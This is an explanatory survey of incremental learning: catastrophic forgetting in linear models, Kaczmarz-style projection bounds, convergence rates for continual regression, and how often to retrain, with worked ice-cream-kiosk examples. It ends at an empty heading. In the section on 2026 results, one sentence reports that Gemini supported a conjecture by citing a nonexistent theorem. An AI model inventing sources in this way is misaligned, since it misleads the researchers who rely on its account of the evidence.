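# Catastrophic forgetting, retraining on past data, and regret bounds for incremental learning

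## Learning from a stream: the setting and its vocabulary

Incremental learning is a form of machine learning that updates an existing model as new data arrive, without training again on all the earlier data. It suits data that come in over time, such as sales records, sensor readings or incoming mail, and data sets too large to process at once. A well-known weakness is catastrophic forgetting, in which an update that fits the new data ruins the model's performance on the old data. Training again on all the data so far avoids most of the damage, but the computation required grows with every batch. Researchers have therefore developed a large body of theory on how close updates that need little computation can come to the results of a learner with access to all the data, and they measure the shortfall as regret.

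The usual alternative to incremental training is batch training. Suppose the owner of an ice-cream kiosk wants a forecast each morning of how many cones will sell that day. In batch training, the owner collects a few summers of records, fits a model to all of them, and then uses that model without changing it. In incremental training, the model is updated every evening with the day's sales, and the older records may no longer be available. IEEE's topic page *Incremental learning* gives three reasons why they might be missing: storage costs, privacy constraints, or the data no longer existing.

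A stream is data that arrive in rounds, one example or one batch at a time. Some streams are what Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, call natural, such as the readings a sensor produces in real time. Others are artificial, where the full data set already exists but is so large that the program has to read it in chunks. The size of a round is also a choice. Gepperth and Hammer (2016), in *Incremental learning algorithms and applications*, describe a continuum from updating after every example, through small batches, to storing all the data and training on it together.

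### Models, weights and loss

A model is a rule that turns an input into a prediction, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in the rule. The kiosk's model can use just one weight, *w*. It multiplies the day's forecast temperature *x*, in tens of degrees, by *w* to predict sales in hundreds of cones. With *w* = 2, the model predicts sales of 200 cones on a day forecast to be 10 degrees. This is the simplest form of linear regression. With more inputs, such as the day of the week or whether it is a school holiday, each input has its own weight, and the prediction is the weighted sum.

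A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was. For regression the usual choice is the squared error, here with a factor of one half that tidies the algebra:

ℓ(*w*) = ½(*wx* − *y*)²

where *y* is the true value, or label. If the kiosk sells 300 cones on that 10-degree day, the loss is ½(2 − 3)² = 0.5. Training is the search for weights that make the total loss small.

One way to search is to take a gradient step. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, so moving a short distance against it lowers the loss. The new weight is *w* − η × gradient, where η, the learning rate, sets the step length. For the squared loss, the gradient is (*wx* − *y*)*x*, which is −1 on the day in question, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight from 2 to 2.1. The step requires only the current weight and one day's record.

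Whether such steps lead to a good weight depends on the shape of the loss. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. The kiosk's loss on that first day is 2 at *w* = 1 and 0 at *w* = 3. Halfway between, at *w* = 2, the loss is 0.5, which is below the line's height of 1. Any weight where a convex loss has zero gradient is a best weight. The squared loss of a linear model is convex in its weights, but the loss of a deep neural network generally is not. *Incremental Online Learning of Randomized Neural Network with Forward Regularization* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists this non-convexity first among the obstacles to updating deep networks on a stream.

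There is one more ingredient. With little data, the best-fitting weights can be wild. After a single day the weight that fits the kiosk's record perfectly is 3, and one day is poor evidence for anything. A common remedy is to add a penalty on large weights and minimise

½ Σ (*wx*ₜ − *y*ₜ)² + ½λ*w*²

where the sum runs over the days so far and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Statisticians call this ridge regression. With one weight the answer is a simple fraction, *w* = Σ*x*ₜ*y*ₜ / (λ + Σ*x*ₜ²). Without a penalty it gives 3 after the first day; with λ = 1 it gives 1.5. The pull towards zero fades as records accumulate, because Σ*x*ₜ² keeps growing and λ does not.

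### What happens in a round

The theory depends on a fixed order of events. Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning*, set it out for a spam filter, and it is the same for the kiosk:

1. The input arrives (the temperature forecast).
2. The learner predicts (the number of cones).
3. The label arrives (the number the kiosk sold).
4. The learner suffers the loss.
5. The learner updates its weights, and the next round begins.

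The learner predicts each label before seeing it, so every example is used first for testing and then for training. Cossu and colleagues call this test-then-train, or prequential, evaluation. It removes the split between a training set and a test set, because the learner's score is its accumulated loss over the stream, including its early mistakes. Orabona (2019) points out in *Online Learning* that the learning rate can't be tuned by running the learner over the stream several times, as is common in ordinary machine learning, because the stream goes by only once.

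Statistical theory usually assumes that data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The theory in Orabona's textbook drops that assumption and allows any sequence, including one that an adversary has designed to make the learner perform badly. Kiosk customers aren't adversaries, but a guarantee that holds against an adversary also holds through a heatwave, a new competitor or a change in taste.

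The protocol assumes that the true label arrives promptly and in full. A spam filter may get corrections only for messages that reached the inbox, and a bank may wait months to learn which loans went bad. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) argues more broadly that many of the assumptions in this literature do not match practical applications, where ordinary batch training would often be enough. This criticism is fair and applies to the kiosk, since a few summers of daily sales fit on any laptop and refitting one weight takes no noticeable time. Incremental updates are justified when a stream is too big, too fast or too private for batch training.

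### What an incremental learner has to do

An incremental learner updates its current model from new data without retraining on all past data. *A Retrospective of the Tutorial on Opportunities and Challenges* (2024) lists four usual requirements: the learner must look at each example at most once, spend limited time on it, use limited memory, and be ready to predict at any moment. Cossu and colleagues make the memory limit more precise, requiring that memory use grow more slowly than the length of the stream. For the strict case, Wang and colleagues also require that the learner start with no earlier training.

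A learner can do well with limited memory. Orabona opens with a game in which a player guesses a number between 0 and 1 each round and incurs a loss equal to the squared error. A good strategy is to guess the average of all the numbers so far, which requires storing only the running average and a count of the rounds.

Research communities differ in how strictly they forbid returning to old data. *Streaming Continual Learning for Unified Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments* (Giannini, Ziffer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of them. In continual learning, a round typically brings many examples, which the program can go over as often as it needs before the next round, and some methods also keep a small store of old examples. In streaming machine learning, a round brings one example or a handful, and the program goes over them only once.

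*Choosing the Best Algorithm for an Incremental On-line Learning Task* (Losing, Hammer and Wersing, 2016) requires an incremental algorithm to keep what it learned earlier and avoid catastrophic forgetting. This is a reasonable goal, but it is better left out of the definition of an incremental algorithm. A learner can meet every demand on time and memory and still forget badly, so how much it forgets should be measured rather than settled by definition.

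### One task, several tasks, more classes

The phrase "incremental learning" covers at least three different problems, and results for one do not automatically hold for the others.

In the simplest setting, data for a single task arrives in batches, as when the kiosk's sales come in each week and the question stays the same. *Online Continual Learning* (2025) calls this instance-incremental learning. Wang and colleagues address this problem and distinguish it carefully from the other two. They explicitly allow the data to drift, even though the task stays the same.

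A sequence of tasks is harder. A task is a stretch of the stream whose data come from one source or distribution. Say the owner closes the beach kiosk in September, opens one on a ski slope, and wants a single model that still works at the beach next June. Much then depends on whether the model is given the task's identity when it predicts. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) calls the setting task-incremental learning when it is. Training a separate model for each task then avoids forgetting, and the interesting question is how much the tasks can share. When the task's identity is not given but the possible answers stay the same, the paper calls the setting domain-incremental learning. Its example is learning to drive in different kinds of weather.

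In class-incremental learning, the set of classes grows over time. For example, a program learns to tell cats from dogs, and later cows from horses. It then has to tell a cat from a cow, although it never trained on the two together. This has proved very hard for deep networks, especially when they are not allowed to store old examples. A method that works well on a steady stream of kiosk sales may not work well here.

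People also confuse "task-based" with "task-incremental", as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. Task-based means that the training data arrive one task after another, with clear boundaries. Task-incremental means that the model is given the task's identity at test time. A stream can have either property without the other.

The names for the field as a whole are also inconsistent. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) treats continual, incremental and lifelong learning as synonyms. According to the IEEE page, they name the same problem, but "incremental" mostly refers to new classes, tasks or domains, which is not what Wang and colleagues mean by it. "Online" is even less consistent. Gepperth and Hammer define incremental learning as online learning with limited memory, while Losing and colleagues define online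 learning as incremental learning with limits on model size and running time. The two papers appeared at the same conference in the same year and share an author. With any paper in this area, it helps to check what the data stream looks like before relying on the label.

### Two offline models to measure against

There are two natural baselines for judging an incremental learner. Both train offline with unrestricted access to stored data, but they differ in how much of the stream that data covers.

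The retrained model is the one that full training on all the data seen so far would produce. Getting it requires retrospective retraining, which means training again on all the data so far each time new data arrive. The hindsight-optimal offline learner is the single fixed model with the lowest total loss on the whole stream. It can be chosen only after the stream has ended, when it is too late to be useful. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction between "offline learning" on the complete data set and "incremental offline learning", which repeats the full fit after every new example.

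The difference is visible over four days at the kiosk. The incremental learner starts at *w* = 2 and takes one gradient step each evening with a learning rate of 0.1. The retrained model is the unpenalized least-squares fit to all the days so far. On the first morning it has no data, so it also uses *w* = 2. The hindsight-optimal weight for the four days is 1.8.

| Day | Temperature | Cones sold | Incremental forecast | Retrained forecast | Hindsight forecast |
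|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | 300 | 200 | 200 | 180 |
| 2 | 10° | 200 | 210 | 300 | 180 |
| 3 | 20° | 350 | 418 | 500 | 360 |
| 4 | 20° | 300 | 391 | 400 | 360 |

On the third morning, the retrained model has data from only two cool days, one of them with unusually good sales, and it forecasts 500 cones. The hindsight weight gives 360, close to the 350 that the kiosk sells. By the fourth evening, the retrained weight has fallen to 1.8, the same as the hindsight weight, because both models now minimise the same total over the same four days. (With a penalty in the retraining, the two would differ slightly.) Before the end of the stream, the two models generally differ, and a learner can be close to one and far from the other.

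Total loss over the four days is 0.93 for the hindsight weight, 1.15 for the incremental learner and 2.63 for the retrained model. The incremental update takes less computation than full retraining and still had lower loss here, mostly because the starting weight happened to be good. If both learners start at 0, the incremental total rises to 9.76, against 6.63 for retraining, and the incremental weight has only reached 1.19 after the last step. A four-day example with a lucky starting weight can't show which method is better in general, so researchers look for guarantees that hold for every stream.

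Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier and one of the seven methods that Losing and colleagues compared, ends up with exactly the model that batch training would give, whatever the order of the examples. It is also among the least accurate of the seven, so matching the retrained model does not guarantee a good model. For more capable models, both theory and experiment are needed to determine whether updates that use only the current model and the newest data can come close to the retrained model, or to the best model in hindsight.

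## What catastrophic forgetting is and when it happens

Updating a model on only the newest data can leave it far from the model that retraining on all the data would produce, and catastrophic forgetting is the extreme case. Psychology researchers known as connectionists first noticed the problem when they used small neural networks to model human memory.

### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it only on the 17 that include a 2. After a single learning trial on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set. Its output was often closer to a wrong number than to the right one. Even its answers to 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which belong to both sets, got worse at first.

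McCloskey and Cohen's other experiment copied a 1959 study of human memory by Barnes and Underwood, in which people learned a list of paired items and then a second list with the same cues and new responses. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people still remembered half of the first list, but the network retained almost none of it. The network learned both lists easily when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them together, so it had room for all the pairs, and the forgetting came from the order of training. They tried adding hidden units, changing the learning rate, giving the network extra practice on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these helped enough.

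Ratcliff (1990) found the same thing in tests of recognition memory, with networks of several sizes. A single learning trial on new items caused a large loss of memory for old ones, and the outputs often became a blend of the old item and the new one. The networks remembered items learned in groups better than items learned singly, but still forgot them badly. The networks also got worse at telling studied items from unseen ones as they learned more, whereas people get better. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, credits these two papers with bringing the problem to the field's attention.

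### Why an update on new data damages old answers

A model uses the same weights for every input, and a gradient computed on new data contains no information about the old data. This is enough to cause forgetting, even in a linear model.

Write *w*·*x* for the model's prediction, the weighted sum of the inputs. A gradient step on a new example (*x*, *y*) moves the weights by −η(*w*·*x* − *y*)*x*. For an old input *x*′, the prediction therefore changes by

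−η (*w*·*x* − *y*)(*x*·*x*′)

The change is large when the model is badly wrong about the new example and the two inputs overlap, meaning that *x*·*x*′ is far from zero. The formula does not include the old label, so the step moves the old prediction toward that label only by chance.

Removing all overlap would prevent forgetting, but it would also stop the model from generalizing. A lookup table stores each answer separately, so it never forgets, but it cannot make a prediction for an input it has not seen. Overlap lets a sale on a 10-degree day improve the kiosk's forecast for an 11-degree day.

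### A measure, and an example with two tasks

To measure forgetting, take the current weights, compute their loss on each task so far, subtract the loss that the model had just after learning that task, and average. The measure is simpler when the tasks are jointly realisable, meaning that one set of weights fits all of them perfectly, and the learner trains on each task until its loss is zero. There is then nothing to subtract, and forgetting after *k* tasks is the average loss of the current weights on the tasks already seen:

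F(*k*) = (1/*k*) Σ ‖*X*ₜ*w*ₖ − *y*ₜ‖²

Here *X*ₜ holds the inputs of task *t*, one example per row, *y*ₜ holds the labels, and the bars denote length, so each term is a sum of squared errors. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) use this definition, without the factor of one half in the squared loss, in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, and the figures below follow them. They call an order of tasks "catastrophic" only if worst-case forgetting under that order does not tend to zero as *k* grows.

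Some researchers instead define forgetting as how far the model's outputs on old tasks have drifted. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025) object in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* that this drift can be large even when the model has improved. Regret, by contrast, measures how each model performs on the next task.

A model with two weights starts at (0, 0) and learns two tasks of one example each. Task 1 has input (1, 0) and label 1. Fitting it gives the weights (1, 0). Task 2 has input (0.6, 0.8) and label 0. The model predicts 0.6 for it, so the error is 0.6. Training until the error is zero subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from the weights, leaving them at (0.64, −0.48). The prediction for task 1 has fallen from 1 to 0.64, and F(2) is (0.36² + 0)/2, or about 0.065.

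This loss was avoidable, because the weights (1, −0.75) fit both tasks, giving 1 on task 1 and 0 on task 2. Retraining on both examples would have found them, but an update on task 2 alone uses no information that distinguishes them from any other weights that fit task 2.

### Each fit is a projection

When a task has fewer independent examples than the model has weights, many settings of the weights fit it perfectly, and these form the task's solution set. For task 1 this is the line where the first weight equals 1, and for task 2 it is the line through (0, 0) and (1, −0.75). The joint solution, *w*\*, is the point where the two lines cross.

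Every gradient step on a task moves the weights along that task's inputs, which lie at right angles to its solution set. Training to convergence therefore ends at the point of the solution set nearest to the starting weights. In geometry this operation is a projection, and for a task with a single example the formula is

*w*ₜ = *w*ₜ₋₁ − (*w*ₜ₋₁·*x* − *y*) *x* / ‖*x*‖²

Stefan Kaczmarz proposed exactly this step in 1937 for solving systems of linear equations one equation at a time. Evron and colleagues use this link to apply results about the Kaczmarz method to forgetting. Tasks with several examples correspond to the block version of the method, which solves a group of equations at each step.

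The table continues the example, with the two tasks taking turns.

| Fit | Task | Weights afterwards | Task 1 prediction (label 1) | Task 2 prediction (label 0) | Distance to *w*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1 | (1, −0.48) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 2 | (0.87, −0.65) | 0.87 | 0 | 0.16 |
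| 5 | 1 | (1, −0.65) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 2 | (0.95, −0.72) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.06 |

The distance to the joint solution *w*\* falls at every fit, including the one that damages task 1. This holds for any jointly realisable tasks in any order, because *w*\* lies in every solution set and projecting a point onto a set never moves it further from any member of that set. A forgetful learner of this kind therefore approaches the joint solution even while it predicts badly on old tasks. Whether those bad predictions matter depends on how soon the stream ends.

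### When nothing is lost, and when nearly everything is

Evron and colleagues show that when a model is trained once on each of two tasks, forgetting is zero for every possible set of labels if and only if every principal angle between the tasks is 0 or 90 degrees. If each task has one example, the only principal angle is the angle between the two inputs. For larger tasks, the principal angles compare the spaces that each task's inputs span, pairing the closest directions first.

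The condition follows from the update. When the two tasks' inputs are at 90 degrees, they don't overlap, so fitting one task doesn't change predictions on the other. If every input in task 2 is a combination of inputs in task 1, the model already fits task 2 and the weights don't change. If every input in task 1 is a combination of inputs in task 2, a model that fits task 2 also fits task 1.

At the other extreme, a learner can forget almost everything over a long sequence of tasks, even when a single model fits them all perfectly. Suppose there are 100 tasks with one example each, the weights (1, 0) generate all the labels, and the learner starts at (0, 0). The first 90 tasks have input (0, 1) and label 0, so the learner already predicts correctly and its weights don't change. Over the last ten tasks, the input turns by 9 degrees at a time until it reaches (1, 0). Each turn requires only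 a small correction, but together the corrections move the weights to about (1, 0.88). The learner now predicts 0.88 instead of 0 on each of the first 90 tasks, and F(100) is about 0.74.

This sequence is harmful because neighbouring tasks are so similar that each fit barely moves the weights closer to *w*\*, and because most of the early tasks are at right angles to the last one, so the remaining error affects them most. Evron and colleagues use the same two features to build their worst case. When the inputs and the joint solution are scaled to length at most 1, forgetting cannot exceed 1, and they prove that the worst case comes within a constant times 1/√*k* of that limit.

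### The angle between two tasks

How similarity affects forgetting depends on how often the tasks return. Suppose two tasks alternate and a single angle θ separates them. After *k* fits, with *k* even, Evron and colleagues show that forgetting is at most

½ (cos²θ)ᵏ⁻¹ sin²θ

when *w*\* has length at most 1, and that some labels reach this bound. The next table evaluates it after one cycle and after ten.

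| Angle between tasks | Worst forgetting after 2 fits | Worst forgetting after 20 fits |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 13° | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| 45° | 0.125 | below 0.000001 |
| 85° | 0.004 | practically 0 |

After one cycle, forgetting is worst at intermediate angles between the tasks. As the cycle repeats, the weights approach *w*\* quickly when the angle is large, and the worst angle moves towards zero. It is about 13 degrees after 20 fits. When the tasks are nearly identical, the weights can take arbitrarily long to approach *w*\*, but forgetting stays small because errors in directions that neither task tests don't affect performance on either. The worst-case forgetting over all angles is close to 1/(2e(*k* − 1)) after *k* fits.

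These results fix the length of *w*\*, which limits what they imply about similar tasks. If the earlier example keeps its labels, 1 for the first task and 0 for the second, but the angle between the inputs shrinks to 5 degrees, the joint solution becomes (1, −11.4), which is far longer than 1. After fitting the second task, the model predicts less than 0.01 on the first, and forgetting is 0.49, close to the maximum for two tasks with these labels. Tasks with similar inputs therefore cause little forgetting after one pass only if their labels are also similar. Near-identical inputs with conflicting labels are still technically realisable, but they require a large ‖*w*\*‖², which multiplies all the bounds below.

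### Tasks that come round again

Many data streams repeat, as with day and night, weekdays and weekends, or seasons. For *T* tasks in a fixed cycle, with *T* at least 3, Evron and colleagues prove that after more than *T* cycles, forgetting is at most *T*²/√*k*, regardless of the number of weights. They also prove a bound of *T*²(*d* − *r*)/(2*k*), which is better for small models, where *d* is the number of weights and *r* is the largest number of independent examples in any task. Finally, they construct tasks on which forgetting is at least *T*²/(24e*k*).

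Repetition therefore prevents catastrophic forgetting, in the sense that worst-case forgetting tends to zero, but the bound is informative only after many fits. Their example is a pedestrian detector that trains in the morning, at noon, in the evening and at night. With these four tasks, the bound of 16/√*k* falls below the trivial ceiling of 1 only after 256 fits, or 64 days. Kong and others later proved a bound of order *T*³/*k*, which falls faster with *k* but grows faster with the number of tasks.

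### Why random order helps

In a random order, each fit uses a task picked uniformly at random from the collection. Forgetting fades even though the learner does not store old examples, mix them into its training, or do anything else to protect old tasks.

This follows mostly from Pythagoras's theorem. A projection moves the weights at right angles to the solution set, so the squared distance to *w*\* falls by exactly the square of the distance moved. In the six-fit example, the first fit lowers the squared distance from 1.5625 to 0.5625, a fall of 1, which equals the squared error on task 1 just before the fit. The falls cannot add up to more than the initial squared distance. If inputs are scaled to length at most 1 and the weights start at zero, the squared error on each task just before it is fitted, averaged over *k* fits, is therefore at most ‖*w*\*‖²/*k*.

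This holds for any task order. When the order is random, the next task is also a fair sample of the whole collection, so a small expected error on it means a small expected error across the collection, including old tasks. But in the 100-task sequence, the next task was nearly always a close copy of the previous one, so doing well on it was no evidence of doing well on the first 90.

In about nine out of ten random orderings of those 100 tasks, the task with input (1, 0) comes either first or directly after one of the 90 tasks with input (0, 1). In these orderings, fitting that task moves the weights to (1, 0), the joint solution, and no later task changes them.

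The Pythagorean argument bounds the error averaged over all the fits. But the learner keeps only its final weights, and their error could in principle be well above that average. No one found a sharp bound for the final weights until 2026.

### From the fourth root of *k* to 1/*k*

For random order, Evron and colleagues proved in 2022 that expected forgetting is at most 9(*d* − *r*)/*k*, where *r* is now the average number of independent examples per task. For a model with a million weights and small tasks, this bound falls below 1 only after about nine million tasks, so a useful theory for large models needed a bound that doesn't depend on *d*.

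*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on forgetting for the plain update, which fits each task completely and adds no penalty. The paper shows that fitting a whole task is equivalent to taking one gradient step, with step size 1, on a different loss, which is half the squared distance from the weights to the task's solution set. Forgetting can therefore be analyzed as stochastic gradient descent, which takes gradient steps on randomly chosen data, but with a larger step size than most existing theory allowed. The bound is proportional to one over the fourth root of *k*. A bound of the same order holds when the learner sees every task once in shuffled order, so forgetting can fade even if no task is repeated.

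*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025) improved the rate for that step to 1/√*k*. The result covers smooth convex losses in general, with the plain update as a special case.

Levinstein and colleagues got further by changing the update. Their learner minimises the loss on the new task plus a penalty, ½λ‖*w* − *w*ₜ₋₁‖², for moving away from the current weights. For a single input of length 1, the weights move only a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the way to the solution set. In the two-task example with λ = 1, they stop at (0.82, −0.24). The predictions are 0.82 on task 1 and 0.3 on task 2, so the learner remembers more of the old task but learns less of the new one than it would without the penalty.

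For a stream of *k* tasks, a constant penalty λ chosen to suit *k* gives a rate of (log *k*)/*k*, and a penalty that increases from task to task gives 1/*k*. With 100 tasks and inputs of length 1, this increasing schedule moves the weights 19% of the way to the solution set on the first task and less than 0.5% on the last. Giving each successive task fewer gradient steps has the same effect. Both schemes require knowing *k* in advance, but *k* is unknown in an open-ended stream.

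Levinstein and colleagues prove that 1/*k* is the best rate that any schedule of such penalties can guarantee on the tasks already seen. A learner that also stores a *d* × *d* table summarising past inputs can avoid forgetting altogether, so the limit applies to learners that carry little more than their weights from one task to the next. Levinstein and colleagues left open whether the plain update, without the penalty, could also reach 1/*k*.

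In April, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) reached a rate of 1/*k*^(3/4) for the plain update and found that its method could hardly improve on that rate. In June, *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) settled the question by proving the 1/*k* rate for the plain update. The proof came from two AI models. Gemini conjectured the key inequality, citing a nonexistent theorem as support, and ChatGPT proved the inequality.

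The proof uses Pythagoras to relate the expected error after *k* fits to how much the next fit lowers the expected squared distance to *w*\*. Deleting any one task from a run of *k* + 1 random tasks leaves a run that is statistically the same as *k* random tasks, so the effect of the extra fit equals the average effect of one deletion. The proof then shows that the effects of all *k* + 1 deletions sum to less than a fixed constant, so the average effect is at most of order 1/*k*.

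*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) gave a simpler proof in October and stated the result for forgetting itself. If the learner starts at zero, fits each task completely and draws its tasks independently, its expected forgetting is at most 10*R*²‖*w*\*‖²/*k*, where *R* bounds the size of the inputs and the loss again includes the factor of one half. Schliserman and Koren credit the underlying rate to the June paper. Their proof also covers steps up to almost twice as long as a full fit, and a version with extra logarithmic factors covers linear classification.

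The following table compares the rates that do not depend on the number of weights. The last column leaves out constant factors.

| Result | Update | Rate | At *k* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues, 2025 | plain fit | 1/*k*^(1/4) | 0.1 |
| Attia and colleagues, 2025 | plain fit | 1/*k*^(1/2) | 0.01 |
| Levinstein and colleagues, 2025 | constant penalty on movement | (log *k*)/*k* | 0.0009 |
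| Levinstein and colleagues, 2025 | increasing penalty on movement | 1/*k* | 0.0001 |
| Dereziński and Dong, April 2026 | plain fit | 1/*k*^(3/4) | 0.001 |
| Dereziński and Dong, June 2026 | plain fit | 1/*k* | 0.0001 |
| Schliserman and Koren, October 2026 | plain fit, or longer steps | 1/*k* | 0.0001 |

Between 2025 and 2026, the proofs for the plain update improved but the update itself did not. The penalty is unnecessary for the best rate, although it may still help in practice. Both proofs of the 1/*k* rate for the plain update assume that tasks are drawn independently and can repeat, so they do not directly cover a single pass through a shuffled list.

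Random order is also a strong assumption, because real streams often change gradually, as the last ten tasks in the 100-task sequence do. Evron and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that many standard tests of continual learning generate their tasks at random, which may make forgetting fade whatever method is being tested.

### What joint realisability assumes away

All the forgetting bounds above assume that a single model fits every task perfectly. Two days in the kiosk's records violate this assumption. Both were forecast at 10 degrees, but the kiosk sold 300 cones on one and 200 on the other, so no weight fits both. A learner that fits each day completely sets its weight to 3, then to 2, and keeps switching between them if the two days recur at random. Its squared error is always 1 on the day it did not just fit, and its average loss over the two days stays near one half however long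 the stream runs.

Ordinary noise is enough to cause this. Schliserman and Koren allow for noise in their general theorem, and with a fixed step size, their bound then includes a term that does not shrink as the stream grows. Reducing the step size to suit the noise and the length of the stream brings the error down, but at a rate of roughly 1/√*k* rather than 1/*k*. Levinstein and colleagues point out that other theoretical work on linear models handles noisy labels by restricting the inputs, for instance by assuming that the tasks' inputs vary along the same set of directions. That assumption removes much of the interference between tasks that the projection account describes.

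The assumption also excludes cases in which a model should forget. If a competitor opens next door and halves the kiosk's sales at every temperature, last year's records conflict with this year's, and a model that still fits them will forecast badly. Under joint realisability, an old task never becomes wrong, so any increase in loss on it counts as damage. The assumption is more plausible for very large neural networks, which have enough weights to fit almost any training set, though fitting noisy records perfectly does not guarantee good forecasts.

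## What it costs to retrain on all past data

Retraining on all the data so far prevents catastrophic forgetting because the loss it minimises includes the old examples. This works even if the tasks don't come in random order and no single model fits them all. When records conflict, the result is a compromise, such as the weight of 2.5 for the kiosk's two 10-degree days.

### Computation, delay and stored data

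A program that retrains after every example goes over one example the first time, two the second time, and so on. After *T* examples it has processed

1 + 2 + … + *T* = *T*(*T* + 1)/2

examples. For a million examples the total is 500,000,500,000, or about 5 × 10¹¹. If the program retrains only after examples 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 524,288, it processes 1,048,575 examples in 20 retrainings. Each retraining then covers one more example than all the earlier ones put together, so the total stays below twice the size of the last. Most training goes over the data several times, which multiplies both totals.

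Suppose one example arrives each second and the computer processes 10,000 a second. The stream of a million examples lasts less than 12 days, but retraining after every example would take about 19 months of computing. The computer would fall behind within three hours, when a single retraining begins to take longer than a second. The doubling schedule needs under two minutes of computing in total. Wang and colleagues stress the delay caused by retraining neural networks, since new batches keep arriving while the network is still training.

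Storage grows only linearly with the length of the stream, but retraining on all past data requires keeping every record, which the law may not allow. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, an organisation may generally keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs the data for its purpose, and people can in some cases require it to erase their records.

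Retraining a large language model even once is a major expense. *TiC-LM* (2025) simulates years of updating a model on successive monthly collections of web pages. Continued training that mixed in some old data, a partial form of retraining, nearly matched a series of models trained from scratch every two years while using 2.6 times less computation.

### How often the model needs retraining

These totals assume that the model needs retraining every round. Sima, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates* that under some conditions it needs retraining far less often. In their setting, the learner may retrain only a limited number of times and predicts with its latest model in between. Their main results assume that the data are realisable and that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

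The learning curve *L*(*t*) is the expected loss, on a new example, of a model trained on *t* examples. Over *T* rounds, a learner that retrains every round has a total expected loss of *L*(0) + *L*(1) + … + *L*(*T* − 1), which is the area under the curve. If a learner retrains less often, its expected loss stays constant between retrainings, so its total is the area under a staircase that meets the curve at each retraining and otherwise lies on or above it.

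Suppose the learner retrains after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on examples, and the learning curve never rises. The model trained on 8 examples predicts the next 8 labels, with a total expected loss of 8 × *L*(8). A learner that retrains every round made its previous four predictions with models trained on 4, 5, 6 and 7 examples. Each of those models had an expected loss of at least *L*(8), so their total was at least 4 × *L*(8). The same argument applies to every block of predictions between retrainings, so the expected loss in each block is at most twice the every-round learner's loss in the block before. Adding up the blocks shows that log₂ *T* retrainings, rounded up if *T* is not a power of two, give at most twice the total expected loss of retraining every round, for any such curve. This bound compares the learner with another online algorithm, not with the best model in hindsight.

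Even fewer retrainings are enough if the loss falls as a power law, 1/*t*^α with α below 1. Sima and colleagues then schedule them so that each stretch between retrainings adds about the same amount to the bound on total loss. This schedule uses about (log log *T*)/log(1/α) retrainings, and its total loss is at most roughly that many times the total from retraining every round. A modified schedule reduces this factor to a constant.

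The next table works this out for a million examples when the loss is 1 before any training and 1/√*t* afterwards.

| Model retrains after | Retrainings | Examples processed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| every example | 1,000,000 | 500,000,500,000 | 2,000 |
| every 1,000 examples | 1,000 | 500,500,000 | 2,950 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … examples | 20 | 1,048,575 | 2,400 |
| 1,250, 44,173, 262,637 and 640,400 examples | 4 | 948,460 | 4,690 |

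Doubling retrains early, when the curve is steepest, so it gives a lower loss than 1,000 evenly spaced retrainings while processing about 500 times fewer examples. Sima and colleagues count each retraining as one call to a training program, whatever its size, and leave measures that depend on size to future work. By their count, the power-law schedule in the last row needs a fifth as many calls as doubling (4 instead of 20), but it processes only about 10% fewer examples, since the last few retrainings process most of them. The power-law schedule is therefore most useful when each retraining requires a lot of work regardless of its size, such as testing and approving the new model.

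The saving also depends on the loss curve. If the loss falls as 1/*t*, retraining every round gives a total loss of about 15 over a million examples. Retraining once, after the 1,000 examples given by Sima and colleagues' formula, gives a total of about 2,000. For this curve, the number of retrainings needed to stay close to the every-round total grows roughly with log *T*. Sima and colleagues also construct a curve that stays between two power laws but still requires nearly log *T* retrainings. When the curve follows a power law with an unknown exponent, an adaptive version of their schedule estimates the exponent from the model's losses in use.

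### The test on handwritten digits

Sima and colleagues tested the power-law schedule on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, with a small neural network and streams of 100 to 10,000 images. With α set to 0.5, their formula schedules three retrainings in a stream of 10,000 images, after about 136, 1,585 and 5,412 images. On the longest streams, the network made about three to four times as many mistakes as one that updated every round, and the ratio was still rising slowly.

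This experiment does not test the theorem directly, because the network updated every round never retrained in full. It took one gradient step per round on 256 images sampled from those seen so far. Over 10,000 rounds it processed about 2.5 million images, counting repeats, while the network on the sparse schedule processed about 14,000. The difference in mistakes therefore reflects both the sparse network's staleness between updates and its much smaller amount of training.

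### Data that change, and a limit on all schedules

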